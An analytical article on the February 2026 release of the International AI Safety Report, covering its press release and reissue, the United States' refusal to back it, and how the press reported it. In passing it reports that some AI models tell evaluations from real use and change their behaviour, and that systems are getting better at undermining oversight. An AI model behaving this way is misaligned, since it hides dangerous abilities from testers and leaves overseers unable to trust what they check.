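# The launch and reception of the International AI Safety Report 2026, from its release to the India AI Impact Summit

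## The report, the people behind it and the New Delhi summit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a scientific review of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and analysing images. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the project. The review came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It is the second in a series. Here, "the Report" means the 2026 edition, and "the first edition" means the one published in January 2025.

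### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

The series began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its founding text is a short statement by the summit's chair, published by the UK government as *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The countries present agreed to support an independent international review of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the review and promised a secretariat. Under the statement, the review would summarise existing research instead of producing new material, and would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

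An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) credited 96 experts with the work and thanked the British government for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence.

A yearly report soon looked too slow. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the first of two short "Key Updates", explained that significant changes can now happen within months and sometimes weeks. This update, published on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities and put the best systems at over 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering problems, against about 40% in late 2024. The figure was already out of date on the day of release, when the announcement, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of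 the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), gave it as over 70%.

The second update, on safeguards, followed on 25 November under the same main title. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that skilled attackers could still get past a model's protections about half the time with ten tries.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, all of which the first edition had covered. The new table of contents also has no counterpart to the 2025 sections on the global divide in AI research and on market concentration. Bengio writes in the foreword that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is highest, and that a narrower review would complement the United Nations' new scientific panel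 on AI instead of duplicating it. Both reasons are sensible, but the narrower scope excluded several subjects that India had put near the centre of its summit.

### Who does what

The chair, Bengio, holds most of the formal power. The project's rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give him the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Officials wrote the rules for the first edition but still presented them as current in July 2025, when they updated the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice about how the project works.

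Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national institute for computer science, led the drafting. The writing team had a little over 30 members. The figure usually given for the Report, "over 100 experts", also includes the advisers, among them senior researchers with quite different outlooks, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan. Press releases for the two updates described all hundred as authors, which overstates how many people wrote the text.

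Outside reviewers also read a consolidated draft. Industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Civil society reviewers included AI Safety Asia, the non-profit that later co-hosted the Report's launch reception in New Delhi.

Governments take part in the report through its Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country or organisation nominates one person. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations plus the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. The United States had a nominee in July 2025 but is not on the final list. Nominees come from academia, government and industry. The July 2025 membership list, in the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report*, includes Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, for India, Yi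 Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for China, a departmental chief scientific adviser for Britain and a Sony executive for Japan.

Panel members comment on drafts. If they cannot agree, Bengio decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Their role in the Report is "technical feedback only", and the panel endorses no policy. British officials do, however, expect members to share and promote the findings in their own countries. In its press releases, the project describes the Report as "backed by" a number of countries, which means that their governments have associated themselves with the work by nominating panel members, without thereby agreeing with any policy.

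The British government has a larger role than any other state. It commissioned the series, the Crown owns the copyright, and the secretariat works mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The Report lists nine secretariat staff there and five at Mila, the Montreal AI institute where Bengio has long worked. The secretariat convenes the panel, collates its comments and advises Bengio on making the text suitable for policy readers. The UK government undertook, on its page for the first edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

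On the same page, the commissioner says that neither industry nor government influenced the content. This assurance deserves only modest weight because the commissioner is vouching for itself. The published rules are better evidence of independence, since they give a scientist the final say and let dissenters record their disagreement.

### Why it recommends nothing

The 2023 mandate ruled out recommendations, and the rulebook also states that reports "will be neutral on policy issues". When the UK government announced these rules, it said they drew on the practice of bodies such as the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Neither the mandate nor the rulebook argues for neutrality at length. A plausible reason is that nominees from China, the EU and Saudi Arabia, which have very different legal systems, are much more likely to agree on what the evidence shows than on what a legislature should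 do about it.

Neutrality also suits the problem the Report aims to help with, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may therefore adopt measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

The first edition already described the dilemma. In 2025 Bengio warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", and that delay might make it impossible to reduce a risk. In 2026 the introduction describes early measures as possibly "ineffective or even harmful", and the executive summary adds that they may become entrenched. The newer wording presents acting too soon as somewhat riskier. The change is small, but a reader wary of regulation would find more to quote in the second edition.

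Biological weapons are the clearest example of the dilemma. In 2025 several developers tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon, though nobody had shown that they would. The companies released them anyway, with extra safeguards as a precaution.

### Three questions

The Report has three chapters, one for each of its questions. The first covers what general-purpose AI can do now and may do later. Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human supervision, could reliably finish some coding jobs that take a programmer about half an hour. A year earlier the figure was under ten minutes. The October update had already put the length above two hours, but at a success rate of only 50%. Abilities were also "jagged". The same systems that reached gold-medal standard on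 International Mathematical Olympiad questions had trouble counting the objects in a picture. These findings describe AI in late 2025, since the Report uses evidence published before December of that year.

The second chapter sorts the risks of these systems into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are the effects of wide deployment, such as changes in the labour market. On cyberattacks, the report cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but it leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The report also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This weakens safety testing because a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

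The third chapter is about managing the risks. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to handle risks as their models improve. Most efforts to manage risks remain voluntary. Because every known safeguard has weaknesses, the report describes "defence-in-depth", in which developers layer several safeguards so that one may work where another fails.

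The full text runs to about 150 pages before the references. Its sections point out gaps in the evidence and challenges for policymakers but offer no direct advice. There are also two shorter versions, a three-page executive summary inside the volume and a longer extended summary for policymakers. With the first edition, the British government issued translations of the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, which together with the English original covered the six official languages of the UN.

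### The summits and what India meant by "impact"

The Report's timetable has followed the summits from the start, but the summits have moved away from the safety concerns that produced it. The Bletchley Park summit focused on those concerns, particularly misuse of AI and loss of control over it. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, were represented there, as was the EU. In Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen technology companies signed voluntary safety commitments and a group of governments agreed to set up a network of AI safety institutes. The co-hosts, South Korea and Britain, also put innovation and inclusion on the agenda. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a history of the summits from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, reports that some critics thought this diluted the original purpose.

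President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with representatives from more than 100 countries. MP-IDSA credits France with steering the summit series away from safety and towards economic opportunity, and calls the closing statement's recognition of AI safety weak. The United States and Britain did not sign the statement. The project presented the report's first edition in Paris, so a summit focused on matters other than safety would not have been a new setting for the second.

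Modi announced at the Paris meeting that India would hold the next summit, the first of the series in the Global South. The summits' names reflect some of the change in emphasis, from "safety" at Bletchley Park to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. IndiaAI's official page, *About the Summit*, explains "impact" as a move from "high-level political statements to demonstrable impact". PIB, the Indian government's press office, wrote of "measurable social and economic outcomes". In practice India meant development, with AI that reaches farmers, patients and schools in local languages, and computing power and data spread beyond a few countries and companies. Neither the official page nor the longer background note sets a target for measuring the impact later.

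The organisers arranged the programme under three "sutras", or guiding principles (people, planet and progress), and seven working themes called "chakras". One theme was "Safe and Trusted AI", though the meaning of safety had shifted. IndiaAI's *Background Note* treats it mostly as a matter of access to tools, such as software for auditing algorithms, detecting bias and testing a model before release. The organisers wanted poorer countries to have these tools too, and they were wary of regulation that "may stifle innovation". The theme overlaps with the Report on testing, but much less on questions such as loss of control.

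Two ministers wrote forewords that tried to connect the Report with the summit. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, wrote that the Report "will be showcased" there. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to the readiness of institutions. He also called for fair access to computing power and data. Vaishnaw wrote favorably of the Report and brought back some subjects that its writers had removed.

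Sources use the same name for a week of events and for the leaders' meetings within it, which makes the summit's dates easy to confuse. IndiaAI gave 19 and 20 February 2026 for the high-level summit. The wider event opened on 16 February and was due to close on the 20th, according to *'India-AI Impact Summit' to focus on 7 Chakras for real-world applications*, a preview in the Indian newspaper The Hitavada. The newspaper expected 15 to 20 heads of government and more than 50 ministers. A later account, Anantam IAS's *AI Impact Summit 2026 New Delhi*, gives 21 February as the event's last day and the 19th as the date of the main leaders' segment. Anantam IAS is a weak source, an exam-preparation site that omits Paris from its list of summits, but the summit's non-binding declaration did come out on 21 February.

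## The press release of 3 February and its reissue

The project announced the Report in a press release on 3 February 2026, with quotations from Bengio and from Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. One or two days later it reissued the release with a link to the Report and a third quotation, from the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose government was about to host the summit. Copies of both versions remain online.

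### Two versions of one release

Bengio's office, formally the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026), issued the release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. It used PR Newswire, which organisations pay to send announcements to news agencies, newspapers and websites, many of which republish them automatically. The Italian news agency Adnkronos had a copy online at 11.02 Italian time on 3 February (10.02 in London and 5.02 in Montreal).

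A wire service cannot take back a release that has spread like this. If the issuer wants a change, the service sends out the whole text again with a label on top, in this case "update for completeness". A note below the label gave the original's title, date and issuer and said that the organisation had told PR Newswire of changes. The full text followed, and a line at the end listed what was new. Editors who had already run the first version could replace it, run both, or leave it as it was. As the label suggests, the Office was adding material, and it did not present the change as correcting an error.

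The Australian agency AAP carried both texts. Apart from the label and the notes, the reissue differs from the first version in only two places. The Report's name in the first paragraph is now a link, and Vaishnaw's quotation appears after Narayan's, just before the closing background paragraph. The first version mentioned India once, as the host of a summit "later this month".

The last line of the reissue lists "an additional quote" but does not name the speaker, who was India's minister. Neither note gives a reason for the addition.

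The reissue most likely dates from 5 February, or possibly from late on the 4th in Montreal. Its text keeps the old dateline of 3 February and the statement that the Report "is released today". AAP's copy is dated 5 February, as is the copy on the website of La Ragione, an Italian newspaper, but the web address of AAP's page contains the digits 20260204, which appear to stand for 4 February. The two dates could both be right, because an item sent from Montreal on the evening of the 4th would arrive on the 5th in Rome and Sydney. The copy on Kyodo News PR Wire, a Japanese distributor of press releases, has the same labelled text, which confirms the wording, but the only date in it is 3 February.

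PR Newswire's own page is the most misleading copy. It has the original headline, the dateline of 3 February and no update label, but it includes Vaishnaw. Anyone who saw only that page would conclude that the summit's host had been part of the announcement from the start.

### The three quotations

Bengio's quotation expresses the most concern of the three. He speaks of "significant leaps" in what models can do and in their potential risks, and calls the gap between the pace of the technology and people's ability to put effective safeguards in place "a critical challenge". He is a little warmer in the foreword to the Report, where he also mentions daunting challenges but adds that working with so many experts was a source of hope.

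Narayan talks mostly about benefits, saying that AI will bring better public services, new jobs and innovations that change lives, and that people must trust it if it is to reach its potential. The minister says the government is determined to keep people safe, but doesn't name a risk, a safeguard or a finding of the Report. The promise of jobs is more confident than the evidence supports. Bengio and colleagues found that economists disagree about AI's effect on employment, and that demand for early-career workers shows some signs of falling in occupations such as writing. Narayan doesn't mention India or the summit in the quotation, but looks forward to New Delhi in a foreword to the Report.

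Vaishnaw's quotation is the longest, at about 120 words, and the most technical. It repeats the last four paragraphs of the minister's six-paragraph foreword word for word, so the reissue contains no statement from India that the Report lacks. It even keeps a slip in which AI safety is closely tied to "safety", among other things. The abbreviation AI appears five times in the quotation, each time with a lowercase L in place of the capital I, an error found nowhere else in the release. Text copied from a PDF or a scan often contains this error.

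Vaishnaw begins with safety measures that the Report covers. The first is model evaluations, here meaning tests of whether a model can do something dangerous. The second is "dangerous capability thresholds", levels of ability that a developer or regulator decides in advance will require a response. Under an "if-then" commitment, if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, for example by giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, the developer must add agreed protections or withhold the model.

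Commitments of this kind suit the evidence dilemma rather well, because governments and companies can agree on what to do if a danger arrives without first agreeing on whether it will. The weak point is testing, since a model that can tell a test from real use might cross a threshold unnoticed. Thresholds also depend on measurement, and Vaishnaw concedes that the world's risk management frameworks are "still immature" and short of quantitative benchmarks.

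The second half of the quotation is closer to India's programme for the summit. Vaishnaw calls for "responsible openness" of AI models, fair access to computing power and data, and international cooperation. Openness here most likely means open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. Bengio and colleagues see large benefits in them for people and institutions with fewer resources. They also point out that developers cannot recall these models after release and users can remove the safeguards more easily. With the word "responsible", Vaishnaw acknowledges this conflict but does not say how to resolve it.

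Fair access to computing power is more of an Indian addition. The Report's opening chapter treats computing power mainly as a driver of progress and as a cost, since developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Vaishnaw makes access to it a condition of safety in the Global South. He also writes that gaps "must be addressed" and that openness and access are "essential". The same sentences appear in the foreword, but the Report makes no policy recommendations, so these are Vaishnaw's demands and not findings.

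### The six highlights and the Report

Most of the release consists of six highlights. The Report has a similar list of seven "key developments" since the first edition, and comparing the two shows what the Office chose to promote. Both lists cover capabilities, adoption, biological misuse and cyberattacks. The release includes the Report's point about unreliable safety testing in a broader highlight on safeguards. It omits the items on new training techniques and companies' safety frameworks, and adds one on deepfakes.

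The selection leans towards misuse, since half the highlights concern people who use AI to do harm. The release omits loss of control, one of the main concerns at Bletchley Park, and the Report's sections on the labour market and human autonomy, which make up its category of systemic risks. The Office also left out the safety frameworks, so the first version had nothing on thresholds or if-then commitments. In the reissue, only Vaishnaw's quotation mentions them.

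The capabilities highlight is accurate but lacks context. According to the release, AI systems outperformed PhD-level experts on science benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Bengio and colleagues make the same claim about some benchmarks, such as the graduate-level test GPQA Diamond. They also warn at length that such scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, partly because models may have seen the same or very similar questions during training. The release keeps the word "jagged" but does not mention the weakness of the tests.

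Both documents state that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users. The Report later gives the same number for OpenAI's ChatGPT alone, up from 200 million a year before, so the true total was probably higher. The Report's introduction puts the number of people who use general-purpose AI in their daily lives at almost a billion. Both documents also estimate that adoption was below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

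The release is less careful about deepfakes. Its highlight describes incidents as "on the rise" and fake intimate imagery as increasingly common, and cites a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in the simulated undressing of women. In their section on deepfakes, Bengio and colleagues write only that the vast majority of such apps target women. They use an OECD database to show a rise in reported incidents, but add that systematic data on how common or severe the harms are remains limited, a caveat the Office left out. Victims often stay silent out of embarrassment or fear. A growing number of reports is good evidence that the problem exists, but weaker evidence of how fast it is growing.

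The highlight on biological weapons follows the Report almost word for word but leaves out the Report's uncertainty about how much material barriers still hold back someone who has the instructions.

The release's cyberattack highlight says that an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in "a major cybersecurity competition". In the Report, the summary of the cyberattack section adds that over 400 teams took part, most of them human, and that the agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. But the body of the same section gives the 77% as a result from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held by the American defence research agency DARPA. Competitors there used AI systems, and the 77% refers to vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, so the ranking deserves some caution.

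One contest shows little about attacks in general. The release leaves out Bengio and colleagues' example of an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level competition and then solved no challenges in a professional one. It also omits their statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world.

The last highlight, on safeguards, is milder than the Report. According to the release, some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour, which creates "new challenges" for testing. The release leaves out the Report's warning that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected, which is the important part for a policymaker.

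The February release says the Report was backed by a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. This describes the governments' role more exactly than the November 2025 release for the second Key Update, which called the project "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". The nominees came from 29 countries and three organisations, so "more than 30" is correct only if countries and organisations are counted together.

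The background paragraph still describes over 100 experts as authors, as the releases for the two updates did. The Office could have taken this from the Report's introduction, which counts the advisory panel as part of the writing team.

### Half an hour or several hours

One claim in the first highlight seems to contradict the Report. According to the release, AI systems became able to autonomously complete some software tasks that would take a human programmer "multiple hours". The Report's list of key developments gives "about half an hour" for tasks that AI agents can complete reliably. The figures differ because they are based on different required success rates.

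Both figures match results that Bengio and colleagues take from a 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues, who put together 170 tasks in research and software engineering. The researchers measured each task's difficulty by the time a human professional needs, from a few minutes for bug fixes to days for new features. They then looked for the task lengths at which an AI system succeeds 50% and 80% of the time.

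| Required success rate | Longest tasks for the best systems in 2025, by human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | Just over 2 hours in one section of the Report, 2.5 hours in another |
| 80% | 20 to 30 minutes |

Such a system would finish about 50% of tasks that take a programmer a little over two hours, and about 80% of tasks that take 25 minutes. Success rates fall quickly as tasks get longer, and models that complete half of the 2.5-hour tasks complete fewer than a quarter of the four-hour ones.

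Different success rates therefore explain the gap. "Multiple hours" fits the 50% figure, which the project had used in its October update, and "about half an hour" fits the 80% figure. The release is accurate because it claims only that AI can complete "some" such tasks. But it gives no success rate, so readers could not know that AI would succeed at a two-hour task about half the time.

"Reliably" is also a generous word for an 80% success rate. Bengio and colleagues write that this is probably below the standard required for unsupervised work in many professional settings. The test tasks were tidier than real work, where programmers often have incomplete information and have to coordinate with others.

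The half-hour figure fits the longer trend. The length of task that AI can complete at 80% success had been doubling about every seven months, or slightly more than tripling each year. At that rate, thirty minutes at the end of 2025 implies about nine minutes a year earlier, and the Report gives "under 10 minutes". By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so both figures now understate what AI can do.

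### Reprints and languages

The release seems to have circulated only in English. There is no sign of a version in German, Spanish, Chinese, Korean or even French, although the announcement came from Montreal. Adnkronos and La Ragione put Italian labels around the English text, and Kyodo News PR Wire added a note in Japanese explaining that it publishes releases exactly as the issuer submits them. DFKI, a German research centre, announced the Report in *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), which is a separate text and not a translation of the release. For the first edition, the British government had issued the executive summary in six languages.

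Whether an English-language reader saw the Indian minister depended on the copy.

| Copy | Version | Vaishnaw quotation |
|---|---|---|
| AAP, 3 February | First | No |
| AAP, 5 February | Reissue, with label | Yes |
| Kyodo News PR Wire | Reissue, with label | Yes |
| PR Newswire's own page | Updated text, without label | Yes |

La Ragione, like AAP, published the first version on 3 February and the reissue two days later, and left both online. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reprints wire releases on its website, posted its copy on the day of the launch, before the reissue.

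These copies of the press release are not journalism. Adnkronos labels its copy as promotional content and assigns editorial responsibility to PR Newswire, and AAP states that it had no part in creating the releases it carries. The number of websites with the text reflects how widely the wire distributes its material, and is weak evidence of how many editors thought the Report worth covering.

The Vietnam Investment Review ran the first version, without Vaishnaw, under a new headline and with a new opening line that describes the risks as "requiring governance attention". That goes further than the Report, which states that including a risk does not necessarily mean that it is likely or severe, or that it requires policy action. The Review kept the British minister's praise but cut the background paragraph, the only place where the release discloses that the British government commissioned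 the Report and houses its secretariat.

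## The United States withholds its backing

The United States nominated a member of the Expert Advisory Panel for the first edition, but the 2026 Report lists no American nominee. Neither the Report nor the press release draws attention to the change. It became public on launch day, when Harry Booth wrote in TIME that the United States had declined to back the new edition. Bengio confirmed this to Booth and said the Americans had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

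TIME also contacted the Department of Commerce, which had supplied the earlier American member, and got no response. Booth's article does not date the decision or name the official who made it. Booth wrote that it was unclear whether the United States disliked the content or was simply retreating from international agreements. The government does not seem to have explained the decision since.

TIME's newsletter from the same day, *AI could reshape clinical trials and the business of pharma*, put the story more strongly. Under the heading "U.S. snubs international AI safety report", it said the Trump administration had declined to sign off on a "global intergovernmental report". That suggests a text that governments negotiate and approve, like a summit declaration, but the Report is not that kind of document.

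### What a signature would have meant

The project's published rules include no step where a government signs anything. Under the UK government's 2024 text, the panel meets at least twice during work on a report, and members see a near-final version before deciding whether to have an objection printed.

"Signing" therefore most likely meant agreeing to appear on the list of nominators. The secretariat may have added a formal step since the first edition without publishing it. Even so, a signature would have committed Washington to very little. The Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported its development. The main obligation is that Britain expects members to promote the findings at home.

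The refusal probably changed little in the text. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate, so the published version may well include some of the American feedback. Many American researchers also took part. The writers include people at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the largest American AI companies reviewed a draft.

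The refusal matters more for what happens after publication. The panel no longer includes anyone whose role is to promote the findings inside the US government. Most of the risk management that the Report describes is voluntary, and the US government is better placed than any other to change that for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are all American companies. The United States also gave up the chance to record a disagreement in a footnote, which would have been much more informative than leaving its name off.

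### Thirty countries become twenty-nine

The Report's list of 32 nominators (29 countries and three organisations) begins with the word "including", so it may be incomplete. But Bengio and colleagues gave the same count on Bengio's website on 6 February.

Earlier documents show how the membership changed. Bengio (2024) presented the first, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, as the work of 75 experts, including the panel.

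| Document | Countries | Organisations | American nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 30 | EU, UN | Saif M. Khan, Department of Commerce |
| First edition, January 2025 | 30 | EU, OECD, UN | Saif M. Khan, Department of Commerce |
| UK government's list, July 2025 | 30, two of them yet to nominate | EU, OECD, UN | Abby Warren, Department of Commerce |
| Key Updates, October and November 2025 | 30 | EU, OECD, UN | No individual members listed |
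| The Report, February 2026 | 29 | EU, OECD, UN | None |

The United States is the only country to have left the panel since the first edition, and no country has joined. The lack of new members is probably due to how the British government set up the panel. It drew the members from the 30 nations it had invited to the Bletchley Park summit and kept to that group even after more than 100 countries had sent representatives to Paris, so other governments had no obvious way to join.

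The press release's phrase "more than 30 countries and international organisations" makes the change harder to see, because readers can easily take it to mean more than 30 countries, plus the organisations.

Aryamehr Fattahi (2026) made this mistake the day after the launch, in *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications*, a briefing for the British research organisation BISI. Its summary describes the Report as "backed by over 30 countries". Further down, Fattahi counts more than 30 countries "alongside" the three organisations, which would make at least 34 nominators. None of the lists has had more than 30 countries, even with the United States on it. The briefing does not mention the American refusal, so its readers could easily have thought that support was growing. Booth's figure of 30 countries and organisations together was slightly too low.

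### When the Americans left

The change of president is one possible explanation, since the American backing in 2025 came from the previous administration. The first edition was finished on 5 December 2024, while Joe Biden was still in office, and published on 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump's inauguration. Khan had already been the American member for the interim report.

But the Trump administration did not leave the panel at once. The UK government's list of 4 July 2025 names Warren as the American member. She is a lawyer, and her US Department of Commerce biography, *Abby Warren*, says she oversees legal and policy issues related to AI and other emerging technologies. She was previously chief counsel for oversight and investigations on the Senate's commerce committee. It is not clear whether she wrote the American comments on the drafts herself.

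A vacancy does not explain the missing name either. In *Opening Statement of Abby Warren*, Warren (2026) told a Senate committee on 23 July 2026 that she still held the same post. By then Trump had nominated her to be assistant secretary for export administration, in the bureau that controls exports of sensitive technology. She did not mention the Report. Changes of nominee were also routine. Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and the OECD replaced theirs in the first half of 2025. Australia and the Philippines had no nominee in July 2025 but are on the final list.

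It is less certain when the United States left. The second Key Update, published on 25 November 2025, still described a panel from 30 countries. If that was accurate, the United States left during the ten weeks before the launch, which fits Bengio's account that the country commented on drafts and dropped out at the end. But the same sentence had appeared in October, and Bengio and colleagues may have copied it without checking.

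### Objection to the content or withdrawal from international bodies

There is some evidence that the administration disliked the Report's subject. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce, where Warren works, dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaint at the time that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". Officials with that view would be unlikely to want their department's name on an international AI safety report.

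Yet Warren was on the British list a month after the renaming, so the word "safety" had not been enough to keep the department away. The Report also gave the administration less to object to than the first edition had. It makes no recommendations, and it had dropped bias and environmental impact as subjects. A plausible reason for leaving is still a general dislike of the Report's emphasis on risk, which, unlike an objection to particular passages, could not have gone into a footnote.

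The argument that the United States withheld its backing as part of a general withdrawal from international cooperation rests mostly on timing. In January 2026 the United States left both the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. In the week of the Report's launch, it declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. *US and China Refuse to Sign AI Warfare Pact* (Singh, 2026) reports that about 35 of the 85 nations there supported the text. China also refused to sign but kept its place on the Report's panel, so a government's refusal of one international text on AI evidently does not reliably predict how it will respond to another.

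The American record is also mixed. The United States commented on drafts of the Report in 2025, and it signed the New Delhi summit's declaration less than three weeks after the launch. In July 2026 it took part in a UN meeting on AI, though only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. It probably would not have done these things if it were leaving every international body on principle.

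The two explanations can also overlap. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States refused to sign the closing declaration. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reported the vice president's argument that regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The United States was both objecting to regulation and refusing an international commitment, and it may have done something similar with the Report.

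Later events do not settle the question. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the US government early access to their models, which the renamed centre at the Department of Commerce was to review. Platformer saw this as a reversal of the administration's earlier contempt for safety concerns. The agreements could mean that the administration acknowledged the risks but preferred to deal with them at home, which would favour the withdrawal explanation. They could also mean that officials changed their minds in the spring, in which case the agreements are weak evidence of what officials thought in the winter. The American comments on the drafts would be better evidence, but they are not public, so there is no good way to choose between the explanations.

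### A serious retreat or a symbolic one

Fadumo Osman, a technology strategist who used to test AI systems for Anthropic, saw the refusal as part of a deliberate policy. In Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), Osman connected it with the departures from the climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and with a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. In Osman's view, the common aim is to free American AI companies from international, federal and state constraints. Osman urged Americans to press their representatives to rejoin international work on AI safety, and hoped that India would use the summit to hold the United States to account.

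Osman also answers a defence the administration might have offered, that the United States should not slow down while China races ahead. Osman replies that China backed the Report, and that the Report slows nobody down because it only describes the evidence. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks backing the Report would have hurt American companies. But it also weakens Osman's own explanation, because a wish to avoid constraints is not much of a reason to refuse to back a report that imposes none. A better argument would be that officials did not want critics to quote a government-backed document when calling for regulation later.

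The essay is less reliable on what Bengio said. Equitable Futures attributes to Bengio the view that the refusal was "largely symbolic", but in the TIME article that judgment is Booth's, as is the statement that the Report does not depend on American support. Equitable Futures also puts quotation marks around Booth's paraphrase about the drafts. Bengio's words in the article are milder and express some regret: "the greater the consensus around the world, the better."

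Booth's judgement is sound about the Report itself, since the project completed it on time and under its own rules without an American signature. Bengio may well agree, although as chair he also had an interest in not making too much of the loss. In an interview for the launch, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he did not bring up the United States, and the article does not mention the refusal. He said that he did not expect treaties from the New Delhi summit, that coordination between countries "can be informal", and that such meetings help.

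In the same interview Bengio, speaking as a researcher and not as the Report's chair, argued for a more ambitious long-term goal, an international agreement on AI. He said such an agreement is in each country's rational interest because each wants the others to follow some rules, and he cited the management of nuclear risks as the precedent. American support matters much more for such an agreement than for a scientific review. Scientists can assess the evidence without a government's signature, but rules for the most advanced AI would do little if the country with most of the leading developers stayed out.

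## How newspapers, institutes and governments presented the report

TIME reported the American refusal on launch day. The Guardian, China Daily and the German technology site heise online left it out of their articles on the Report, and nobody mentioned it when two of the Report's writers spoke in Washington a week later. The accounts also differ a good deal in other ways, because each covers different parts of the 150-page text.

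### The Guardian's seven takeaways

The Guardian's explainer, *‘Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions’* (Milmo, 2026), reduced the Report to seven takeaways. It appeared at 5.00 GMT on 3 February, about five hours before the earliest dated copy of the press release, so Milmo had probably seen the Report in advance. The table lists the takeaways in the Guardian's order and shows how much space Bengio and colleagues gave the same subjects.

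| The Guardian's takeaway | Matching part of the Report | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI models are becoming more capable | Opening chapter on what AI is and can do | 28 pages |
| 2. Deepfakes are improving and spreading | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation | 12 pages |
| 3. Companies have added biological and chemical safeguards | Biological and chemical risks | 7 pages |
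| 4. AI companions have quickly become popular | Part of the section on human autonomy | 7 pages for the whole section |
| 5. AI cannot yet carry out fully autonomous cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | 7 pages |
| 6. AI systems are getting better at undermining oversight | Loss of control | 8 pages |
| 7. The effect on jobs is unclear | Labour market impacts | 5 pages |

Milmo reports a projection, based on the seven-month doubling trend, that AI would complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Milmo comments that this is the scenario in which AI becomes a real threat to jobs. The projection soon looked too slow, since the strongest models were often finishing day-long tasks by the end of 2026.

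In the item on deepfakes, Milmo cites one study in which 15% of British adults had seen deepfake pornography and another in which 77% of participants mistook text by ChatGPT for human writing. Milmo adds the Report's caveat that there is limited evidence of malicious actors using AI to manipulate people. In the item on biological weapons, Milmo writes that some studies suggest AI gives a would-be weapon-maker much more help than an internet search, but notes that the result needs confirmation.

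AI companions, chatbots that people use for company or emotional support, have their own takeaway and appear in the headline, although they take up only part of a seven-page section in the report. Bengio told Milmo that their use had "spread like wildfire". Milmo also reports that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or about 490,000 people a week, show signs of an acute mental health crisis. The total is 0.07% of 700 million, so its accuracy depends on how the percentage was measured. As Milmo notes, the figure does not show that chatbots cause such crises. People who are already ill may use them more.

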